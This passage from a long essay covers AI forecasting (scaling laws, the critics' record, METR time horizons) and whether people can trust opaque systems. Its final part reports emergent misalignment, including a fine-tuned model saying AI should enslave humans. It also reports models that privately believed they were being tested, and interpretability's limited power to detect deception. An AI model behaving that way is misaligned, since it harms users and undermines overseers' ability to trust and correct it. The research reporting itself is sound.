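L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,870 + 410.7/2,520 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

This corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens of text. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and implies that a model a quarter of the size should do better if trained on more text with a similar amount of computing. DeepMind trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. Hoffmann and colleagues understood enough about training to predict the effect of changing it, but they knew almost nothing about how either model produced its answers.

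The constants were wrong, however. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the original formula did not fit. The program that searched for the constants had stopped too early, and DeepMind's paper had rounded them too much. The paper also gave margins of error so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The new constants were E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The table shows what both versions give for Chinchilla.

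| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that nothing can remove | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The totals are close, and both versions put Chinchilla ahead of Gopher, but they give different estimates of how much more text would help. With unlimited text, the loss would fall by 0.163 under the original constants and by less than half as much under the corrected ones.

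The disagreement grows for larger models. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) extended the curves fitted to four published sets of training runs to 300 times the largest amount of computing in each set. Curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in how much computing they predicted a model would need to reach a given loss. Some of that spread came from poor fitting, but better fitting does not always remove it. In artificial data, two nearly perfect fits differed by a factor of about 75.

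Even if we could forecast the loss perfectly, we couldn't tell from a loss of 1.94 whether a model can translate Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen, add ten-digit numbers or describe its own workings correctly. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can gain or lose a particular skill with little effect on it. The formula also doesn't explain why loss should follow a power law.

### Deep learning theory in 2025 and 2026

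Simon and colleagues, who are optimists, admit that builders still find their training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in their daily work. They list several explanations for the power laws, including patterns in language and the way networks store information. Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents in advance for realistic networks.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, made a start on this for the amount of training text. They used two measured exponents. The first, β, describes how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. The second, γ, describes how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict given more of the preceding text.

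With more training text, a network can detect weaker links and so make use of tokens further back. If P is the number of tokens in the training text, the usable distance grows as P^(1/2β), and the part of the loss that more text can remove shrinks as

P^(−γ/2β)

If γ were 0.3 and β were 1, the exponent would be 0.15, and ten times as much text would leave about 71 percent of that removable loss. The predictions matched results from small models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. However, Cagnetta and colleagues had to train networks to measure γ, and they have not tested the theory on models close to the size of the best ones.

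Theorists have made more progress on the step size. In the earlier machine with one weight, the slope of the loss increased by 8 for every unit of w, a rate called the curvature. The weight stopped settling when the step size reached 0.25, which is 2 divided by 8. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained real networks using all the examples at every step. The curvature rose until it was about 2 divided by the step size, then hovered there. By 2025, Cohen and others could describe the whole path of such training quite accurately for several methods, but they could not yet explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

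Some of this work saves builders money. The best step size changes as networks get wider, and testing several step sizes on a huge network is expensive. Theorists found a way to scale a network's starting weights and step sizes so that the best setting stays nearly the same, which lets builders tune a small network and reuse the result on a large one. Simon and colleagues note that the theory applies to infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

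The older theories have bigger gaps. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised the labels perfectly. The same kinds of network generalise well when the labels are correct, so a theory that considers only how much a network can memorise can't explain why. *Position* (2026) adds that newer theory often studies simplified networks that are very different from the best current models.

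Simon and colleagues predict a mature theory that will describe totals and averages, much as physics describes the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They leave the workings of particular networks to interpretability research. Even with such a theory, builders could understand their method well and still not know how a given model reached its answer.

### Gold, wings and worms

Missing knowledge has sometimes stopped people from building things. Alchemists tried for well over a thousand years to turn other metals into gold. They could make many attempts, and assayers could tell real gold from imitations. But heating and mixing chemicals never changes one element into another. An atom is gold only if its nucleus contains 79 protons, and nobody knew that atoms had nuclei until 1911. None of the alchemists' methods could have worked, just as no value of w could make y = wx fit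 both examples in the earlier illustration. In 1980 Glenn Seaborg and colleagues used a particle accelerator to make a tiny amount of gold from bismuth, which they could do because they knew they had to change the number of protons.

Early aviators had a more promising approach, but each attempt was slow and dangerous. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. Wilbur Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-powered models in 1896 and then built a larger machine for a pilot. It fell into the Potomac River on both attempts in 1903, the second nine days before the Wrights' first powered flight. Langley could not learn enough from two crashes to fix the design, whereas the Wrights could test a new wing in their wind tunnel in minutes.

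In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The map leaves out whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, how strongly it does so, and how each neuron responds to its inputs. It also omits chemical signals that travel between neurons with no direct connection. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in living worms and found that the responses of other neurons often differed from what the wiring would suggest.

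Allen and Greaves argued that a scan is useless to someone who doesn't know how the scanned parts behave, and the evidence from the worm largely supports them. But partial knowledge can be more useful than they allowed. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues combined a map of the fruit fly's brain with a very simple model of a neuron, and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming.

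The strict reading of premise 2 is also reasonable for the worm. A simulation of *C. elegans* has to match the animal itself, so its builders need to find out how the animal works, whereas someone who only wants a machine that wriggles towards food can build one in many ways.

### When search can stand in for knowledge

The successful searches had a score that was cheap to measure, a great many trials and failures that did little harm.

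| Search | How the builders judged an attempt | Attempts | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Automatic measurement of voltage | About 250,000 | Almost nothing |
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go | 4.9 million games | Almost nothing |
| The Wrights' wind tunnel | A balance that measured lift | About 200 wings | A small metal model |
| Lilienthal's gliders | How the flight went | About 2,000 glides | Injury or death |
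| Langley's piloted machine | Whether it flew | 2 | A wrecked aircraft |

The alchemists could score their results easily and ran many trials, but these conditions are not enough unless the search can reach a working answer. The score also has to reward partial success, as Thompson found. An assayer's test could not show whether one worthless metal was closer to gold than another.

People simulating the worm can run as many trials as they like, and a failed simulation harms nobody. But they lack a good way to score each version. They need detailed recordings from living worms to check it, and quite different settings can produce similar movements.

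Cryptography has had the same problem. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares early cryptography, before Claude Shannon and others gave it a mathematical basis, to alchemy. Someone inventing a cipher by trial and error could easily check that the right person could read the message, but not that an enemy couldn't, since an enemy who broke the cipher had good reason to keep quiet.

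Builders can sometimes create the missing conditions. Developers of driverless cars use simulators so that crashes do no harm. But Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, says in the interview with Sequoia Capital that engineers have to build the simulator and correct it whenever they find it differs from the real world. Some of the knowledge they would have put into the driving software therefore goes into the simulator. ICLR Blogposts gives an example of real trials that would be unfair to other people. A company could let its customer service chatbot learn by trial and error, but customers would suffer from the chatbot's mistakes.

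Builders who can run few trials have to rely on knowledge instead. The builders of the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 never tested the complete design. They had very little uranium, and they understood the physics well enough to rely on calculation and tests of the parts. They were less sure of the more complicated plutonium bomb, so they exploded one in the New Mexico desert first.

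## What the record is worth to a forecaster

When a critic says that we cannot build a machine for a task until we understand the task, a forecaster can start by asking how often such claims have been right. The table lists the main claims from the earlier sections and roughly when a machine refuted each one, except for the last five, which cannot be clearly scored as right or wrong.

| Who and when | Capacity | Understanding it supposedly required | Outcome |
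|---|---|---|---|
| Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958 | Champion-level chess | How people think | Refuted, 1997 |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | High-quality translation | An encyclopedia of everyday facts | Refuted, early 2020s |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Translation, recognising varied patterns | Rules nobody can state, or equations for the brain | Refuted, 2010s |
| Pierce, 1969 | Typing what people say | A native speaker's intelligence and knowledge, in the machine | Refuted, 2016 |
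| Marr, 1977 | Recognising objects | An exact account of what seeing computes | Refuted, 2012 |
| Dreyfus, 1992 | Common sense from hand-entered facts | Skills people cannot write down | Upheld |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Networks that generalise sensibly | The brain's design and a human upbringing | Mostly refuted, about 2020 |
| Fotland, 1997 | Champion-level Go | An expert's patterns, coded by hand | Refuted, 2016 |
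| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Turning left across traffic | The rules drivers follow | Refuted, 2020 |
| Autor, 2015 | Identifying a bird at a glance | The steps people follow | Refuted for photographs, 2015 |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | General intelligence | A theory of intelligence | Unscored; he later dropped the claim about delay |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Superhuman intelligence by 2045 | A deep science of cognition | Reason refuted, date not yet due |
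| Deutsch, 2012 | Creating new explanations | A theory of creativity | Refuted for ideas in mathematics, otherwise unscored |
| Lanier, 2014 | "True" artificial intelligence | How brains work | Unscored |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2023 | General intelligence | A mathematical model of the brain | Unscored, though a related prediction failed |

### From a record to a probability

Ten of these claims have a score, and one of the ten held. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple way to turn such a count into a probability. If s out of n past claims held, the chance that the next one will hold is

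(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before we looked at the record, every long-run success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. The extra 1 and 2 are equivalent to adding one imaginary claim that held and one that failed, so a short record never produces certainty. With no record, the rule gives 1/2. With one success in ten, it gives 2/12, or about 17 percent.

If ten more claims of this kind held but have been forgotten, the record becomes 11 out of 20, and the rule gives 12/22, about 55 percent. Nobody knows how many forgotten claims there are, but there is good reason to think some exist. When a machine beats a champion, journalists look up the people who said it never would, but nobody looks up a person who correctly said in 1970 that some machine would not work.

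A few examples turn up in old sources. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1963 article by Claude Shannon. Shannon did not expect spectacular results from simulating nerve cells "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in our knowledge of how nerves work. By 1983 nobody had produced such results. Muehlhauser also quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article, written when companies were rushing to buy expert systems, which reported that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank thought significant advances in machine intelligence would have to wait for new breakthroughs in programming. They were right that expert systems would not lead to those advances. Adding these two cases brings the record to 3 out of 12 and raises the estimate from 17 to 29 percent.

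The estimate also depends on how we define a claim. Dreyfus's forecast about Cyc is the only one of the original ten that held, and it was about one method. Language models can now answer his question about the birthday kite, so a strict grader might exclude the forecast. The record would then be 0 out of 9 and the estimate 1/11, about 9 percent.

### Nine refutations, two causes

Laplace's rule also assumes that the claims are independent, and these were not. Learned networks produced eight of the nine refutations, wholly or in large part, and fast search produced the other, in chess. If we count each method once, we have two refutations and one claim that held, and the rule gives the next claim a 2/5, or 40 percent, chance of holding.

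A forecaster in 2010 would have seen almost the opposite record. Nine of the ten scored claims existed by then, and only the one about chess had failed. The rule would have given the next such claim a 9/11 chance of holding, about 82 percent. Most of the eight surviving claims then failed within about ten years, because they all relied on the same assumption, that people would have to supply the rules or the features.

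So the count mostly measures how far one method has spread. It is good evidence against a new claim about something that builders can train a network to do. It is much weaker evidence about a capacity that training cannot produce, if there is one, because nearly all the evidence comes from capacities that training did produce.

### Wrong about why, right about when

Most of the claims in the table had no date. A claim that something will never happen can be refuted at any time but never confirmed. "Not until we understand it" is no more useful for planning, since it is consistent with an arrival next year or next century.

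The record looks very different if we add a date ourselves and ask whether machines still lacked the capacity twenty years after each claim. They still lacked it in seven of the ten scored cases. These are the forecast about Cyc and six claims that eventually failed, after waits of 28 to about 60 years. By the rule of succession, seven out of ten gives 8/12, or 67 percent.

Someone who read Dreyfus in 1965 and decided not to invest in machine translation would have done well for decades, even though Dreyfus's reason for thinking it impossible on a digital computer was wrong. The error mattered later, because a reader still waiting for a theory of meaning in 2012 would have had no warning that good translation was only a few years away.

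The waits also get shorter down the table. For the three most recent refuted claims, they were 19 years, 16 years and less than one year. Progress has sped up, but the table exaggerates the trend. A claim from 2015 can be listed as refuted only if somebody refuted it within eleven years, so any claims from that period that will take longer to refute are not yet counted.

### The optimists' forecasts

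People who expected AI to arrive soon have a poor record too. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Chess took forty years. He also said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date.

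I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, was more precise. In 1959 he thought it likely that people would build a really useful artificial brain within a century. If they did, he guessed it would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 1972 and 1989. He expected people to use such a machine to design a better one, after which progress would explode. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting that a machine far more intelligent than any person would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates have passed without such a machine.

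Muehlhauser checked the original sources to find out how typical this was. He concluded that the excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. In his best-known line, from 1960, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". A sentence later, he said that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and dealing with other people face to face. An even more famous quotation, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* that is full of errors, and Minsky denied having said it.

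The first survey of experts, in 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent in more than 50, which means after 2022. Simon and Good were therefore well known but more optimistic than most of their field.

Muehlhauser also tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He thought that with less than 15 hours of reading, mostly guided by people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their excitement. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and John Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus's 1965 paper, which he found largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He admits that hindsight may make him overrate his own judgment. When Minsky bet at a 1961 panel discussion that an IBM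 computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and said he did not know what was going to happen. That answer has held up better than his 1969 letter calling a speech typewriter impossible.

Until about 2010, Dreyfus was a better guide to timing than Simon or Good. The optimists were right that digital computers could do these things, but Simon shared the critics' belief that builders would succeed by working out how people think.

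### Counting missing insights

One way to forecast AI is to list the ideas that are still missing and guess how long each will take. John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth workshop, did this in 1977. He said that progress would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. Muehlhauser traced the remark to a newspaper of that year. The range is so wide that almost nothing could prove it wrong, and an honest count probably could not make it much narrower. A forecaster would have to know how many ideas are missing and how often such ideas arrive, and nobody had correctly counted the missing ideas in advance for translation, vision or Go.

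Insights are hard to count even afterwards. The transformer looks like a major one, and Yudkowsky guessed in 2023 that zero to two more of that size might be enough. But *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central component. If Douglas is right, the field was short of someone to combine existing pieces and test the result, rather than short of a theory.

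### Biological anchors

The alternative is to extrapolate something measurable. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the cost of computing to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computing a human brain does. Her central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations per second.
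2. Use comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much computing it would take to train a machine of similar ability.
3. Project how fast computing will get cheaper, training methods will improve and developers' budgets will grow.
4. Find the year in which somebody could afford the training.

The second step is harder. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a person who learns for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, uses 10²⁴ operations. All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history used about 10⁴¹, which is 10¹⁷ times as many. Cotra added several anchors in between, based on how much data a network with a brain's worth of computing would need, and gave each a weight. Her median was about 2050.

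Yudkowsky replied in December 2021 with an essay that called forecasts of this kind "the trick that never works". Hans Moravec had compared computers with brains in the 1980s and arrived at a date around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and machines use computing so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other does. A machine also needs less computing as its builders learn more. He declined to give his own date but acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

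The lower anchor supports his complaint. Training DeepMind's Chinchilla took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 6 × 10²³ operations, by the usual approximation of six operations per weight per token. That is more than half a human lifetime's worth, and Chinchilla did not transform the world. So the low anchor was too low for the methods of 2022, and the high one is compatible with almost any date. But Cotra had also assumed that builders could make progress by using more computing while they still lacked a theory of intelligence, and this has been a better guide than Yudkowsky's advice in 2008 to expect progress from understanding. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. Neither of her dates has arrived yet, but every revision has made the forecast earlier, as Yudkowsky expected.

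### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, extrapolates performance instead. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have each AI model attempt them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model should complete half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has about an even chance on a task that takes an expert an hour, and its success rate usually falls as tasks get longer.

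Bloom, Broadley and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025. The best model then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extended that trend and predicted that in under five years AI would do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

The line soon proved too cautious. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called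 her forecast much too low and raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

In November METR updated its measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that METR had included tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

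| Forecast or measurement | For when | Longest 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The seven-month trend, extended from March 2025 | November 2026 | About 6 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | End of 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | End of 2026 | Over 100 hours |
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra reports | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

By February the longest horizon was about twice what the seven-month trend implied for November. It had reached half of the 24 hours that Cotra first forecast for the end of the year, with ten months to go. Her corrected forecast may be hard to score because, as she warned in March, METR might struggle to create new tasks long enough to measure the best models.

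Two re-analyses show how far to trust the time-horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of the trend is therefore more reliable than any single point on it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked the assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The assumption fails for short tasks, because tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

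A bigger problem is that METR mostly measures tasks a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. METR added some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, but they rated the newest models as borderline on this kind of work, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier.

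Ordinary office work gives a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics questioned how Naam converted scores from a different index into horizons, but an error in the conversion would have to be very large to close the gap.

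Extrapolation has so far predicted dates more accurately than counting insights has, and it needs no theory of how people or machines do the tasks. But like a scaling law, it forecasts only the quantity someone chose to measure.

### Who still thinks an insight is missing

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The belief was therefore common among experts, but it is almost impossible to score as a forecast. The question had no date, and people can argue about what counts as a current approach. At the time, developers were starting to train language models heavily on problems with checkable answers. If that counts as a new approach, the 76 percent may turn out to be right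 even if AGI comes soon.

Recent critics tend to name narrower gaps. Sutton thinks models need to learn from their own experience, and LeCun thinks they need better ways to represent the physical world. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an essay that Patel quotes, writes that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" in mathematics or discover profound new fields. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward, without that ability. Both can be right, because Ord's remark describes what present systems lack. It becomes a forecast only if someone adds how long the gap will last.

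Earlier in 2026, Patel was still a sceptic and would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind in large part because of the speed of progress in mathematics. He argued that AI research suits machines even better than mathematics does, because developers care mainly about whether a training recipe works, and that progress in the last decade and a half "has not required much new theory anyway". His argument is weaker where it depends on checking recipes, since each check takes an expensive experiment, and Epoch AI's two models recovered only a small part of a recent human invention.

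In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities. He still thinks a system like GPT-6 could not automate all office work, but he now expects automated research to overcome such limits quickly. Others changed their views in similar ways that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several of these changes, including that of the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AI might be able to seize control within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

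In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped correct the Chinchilla formula, gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about feedback. Kokotajlo expects AI researchers made of software to keep finding large improvements even with a fixed supply of chips and data, while Erdil sees too little evidence that this process would continue for long. Erdil's longer estimate doesn't depend on a missing theory of intelligence, so the record of the understanding-first argument is no evidence against it.

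### Questions to ask of a new claim

Suppose a critic says that no machine will found an important new field of mathematics until somebody understands how mathematicians recognise a deep question. A forecaster could ask:

1. By what date, and who will judge? Without answers to these, the claim can't be scored, and "important" leaves plenty of room for argument.
2. What does the critic want people to understand? Here it is the capacity, which is the kind of understanding that builders have most often managed without.
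3. Would the same argument have ruled out something that already exists? Experts can't say how they judge a position in Go either, and self-play produced a champion anyway.
4. Can builders score attempts cheaply, run a great many, and give credit for partial success? In this case they can't, because mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a new field matters.
5. What has happened as people applied more computing to the task? Improvement with scale is a bad sign for the claim. If nobody has seriously tried, the lack of success so far means little.
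6. How did the claim come to the forecaster's attention? One from a list of famous mistakes comes with a biased record attached.

The fourth answer is the critic's best support. It gives a reason to expect the machine later than one that proves theorems. That reason would hold even if somebody explained how mathematicians recognise a deep question, unless the explanation also gave builders a quicker way to score one. The critic may therefore be right to expect a long wait, but the machine could still arrive before the theory does.

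## Relying on systems nobody can explain

When a machine arrives before anyone can explain it, somebody still has to decide what to let it do. In the earlier example, a program produced a fluent translation of a contract that nobody in the office could read, and the staff had to decide whether to sign. The safety claim is about decisions like this:

1. People have good grounds to trust a machine in a given situation only if they have tested it in similar situations or understand it well enough to work out what it will do.
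2. Nobody understands how large learned systems arrive at their outputs.
3. People use these systems in situations unlike the ones they have tested.
4. So in those situations, people do not have good grounds to trust them.

None of these premises implies that anyone will fail to build the machine. The successes that refuted the impossibility claims therefore do not count against the safety claim.

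The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because lacking grounds to trust a machine does not give us grounds to expect harm from it. Someone who eats an unidentified mushroom has no grounds to trust it either, but may be fine.

### Grown, not designed

Yudkowsky made the safety claim in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He called neural networks opaque because "the user has no idea how the neural net is making its decisions", and he thought this would be hard to change. He had a similar worry about programs evolved by trial and selection. Such a program usually does what its builders want "under the tested circumstances", but it may do something else as well. Thompson's circuit, which failed when he opened the laboratory windows, is a small example.

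Yudkowsky feared that these opaque methods would mature first, leaving people with powerful techniques that they could not make safe without redoing decades of work. He compared this to the Y2K problem, in which companies paid heavily to fix old software because nobody had planned for the year 2000. The opaque methods did mature first, although in the same year he voiced this fear, he was also telling people to expect progress from understanding.

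In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argue that developers "grow" AIs. Developers know how the training procedure adjusts the weights, but not what the adjusted weights do. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book, says that AI today looks more like alchemy than chemistry. Alchemists had some recipes that worked, but chemists can often predict the result of mixing two substances for the first time.

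Rahimi had used the same comparison in 2017 to ask for simpler experiments, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that developers should stop. They still expect a "chemistry" of intelligence to be possible. Brains that evolved to make hand axes also designed nuclear reactors, which suggests to them that the two tasks share some principle. They add that people came to understand fire even though nobody can predict which splinter of a burning log will become the first ember to float away. They are less hopeful about understanding particular systems. The machinery behind one behavior of a language model might be in a thousand places in the network, so ChatGPT could stay hard to understand even after decades of study.

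Their argument that understanding is possible gives little indication of how long it will take. Their conclusion that a superintelligence grown in this way would kill everyone also goes well beyond the safety claim. It depends on further premises about what such a machine would aim at and whether anyone could stop it, and we can't establish those just by showing that we don't know how the machine works.

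### Predicting cases nobody has tested

People can often predict the behavior of things they can't explain. A dog's owner knows how it will react to the postman, and developers use scaling laws to forecast the loss of a network larger than any they have trained. Understanding something doesn't guarantee good predictions about it, either. The engineers who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge understood a great deal about bridges, but they overlooked an effect of the wind, and the bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened.

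Premise 1 allows prediction from experience if the new situation is similar to the tested ones, but it is hard to know what counts as similar. People still recognize a cat with elephant skin as a cat, but a network often misclassifies it. KataGo's users had no reason to think that a large ring of stones was a special case.

Testing a language model only on the task it was trained for can miss changes in its behavior elsewhere. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported further training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The researchers found this effect by accident. It almost disappeared when the requests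 in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so insecure code alone was not the cause.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), they have since produced it in several families of models, using bad advice, reinforcement learning and even data that looks harmless. The rate depends on the data, the model and the details of training, so a developer can't assume that the rate measured in one model will hold for the next.

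Looking inside the models has helped. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work that found internal features that the researchers called a "misaligned persona". The activity of these features predicts whether the bad behaviour will spread, and researchers can control the spread by adjusting them. Another group found that a generally misaligned model is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than one that misbehaves only on the narrow task. This is the sort of understanding premise 1 refers to, but it came only after someone had found the behaviour by accident. Some researchers now hope to predict misalignment from the training data, as in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026). A method that did this reliably would give people some grounds to trust a model even if nobody could fully explain it.

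### How far interpretability reaches

Interpretability research tries to find out how trained networks compute their outputs. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a goal for the field to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He compared this goal to a brain scan for AI. When the essay appeared, Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features, or internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. He feared that extremely capable systems would arrive before the field reached his goal.

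Since then, researchers have found ways to put some of a model's internal state into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. The first turns an activation, the list of numbers inside the model at one point in its computation, into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the model's state.

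Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so, and other methods supported this reading. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and it barely penalizes a false detail if the second copy can still reconstruct the numbers.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a book-length study of a set of patterns in its models that it calls the J-space. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) explains that the company compared these patterns to a well-known theory of conscious thought and developed a new tool for examining them. Anthropic did not say that its models are conscious like people.

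These tools reveal parts of what a model computes. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in a May 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that nobody should expect a complete account, because a model whose weights fill terabytes is too complex to compress into an explanation a person could follow. One of their examples was a DeepMind study of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It took months, and the explanation held only partly when the researchers changed the question format. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to study broad patterns in a network, as meteorologists study weather systems.

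They may be right about the best way to make progress, but broad patterns help less with rare failures. For example, a weather forecast can be good on average and still miss a storm that sinks a ship.

Neel Nanda, who worked out how the small networks add, has become more cautious too. In May 2025 he wrote that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, because researchers who find nothing wrong can't tell whether they have missed something. He still thought it useful as one safeguard among several. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and the rest of their team at Google DeepMind said they had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems they could solve directly. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes their view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models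 acting over long periods in complicated surroundings.

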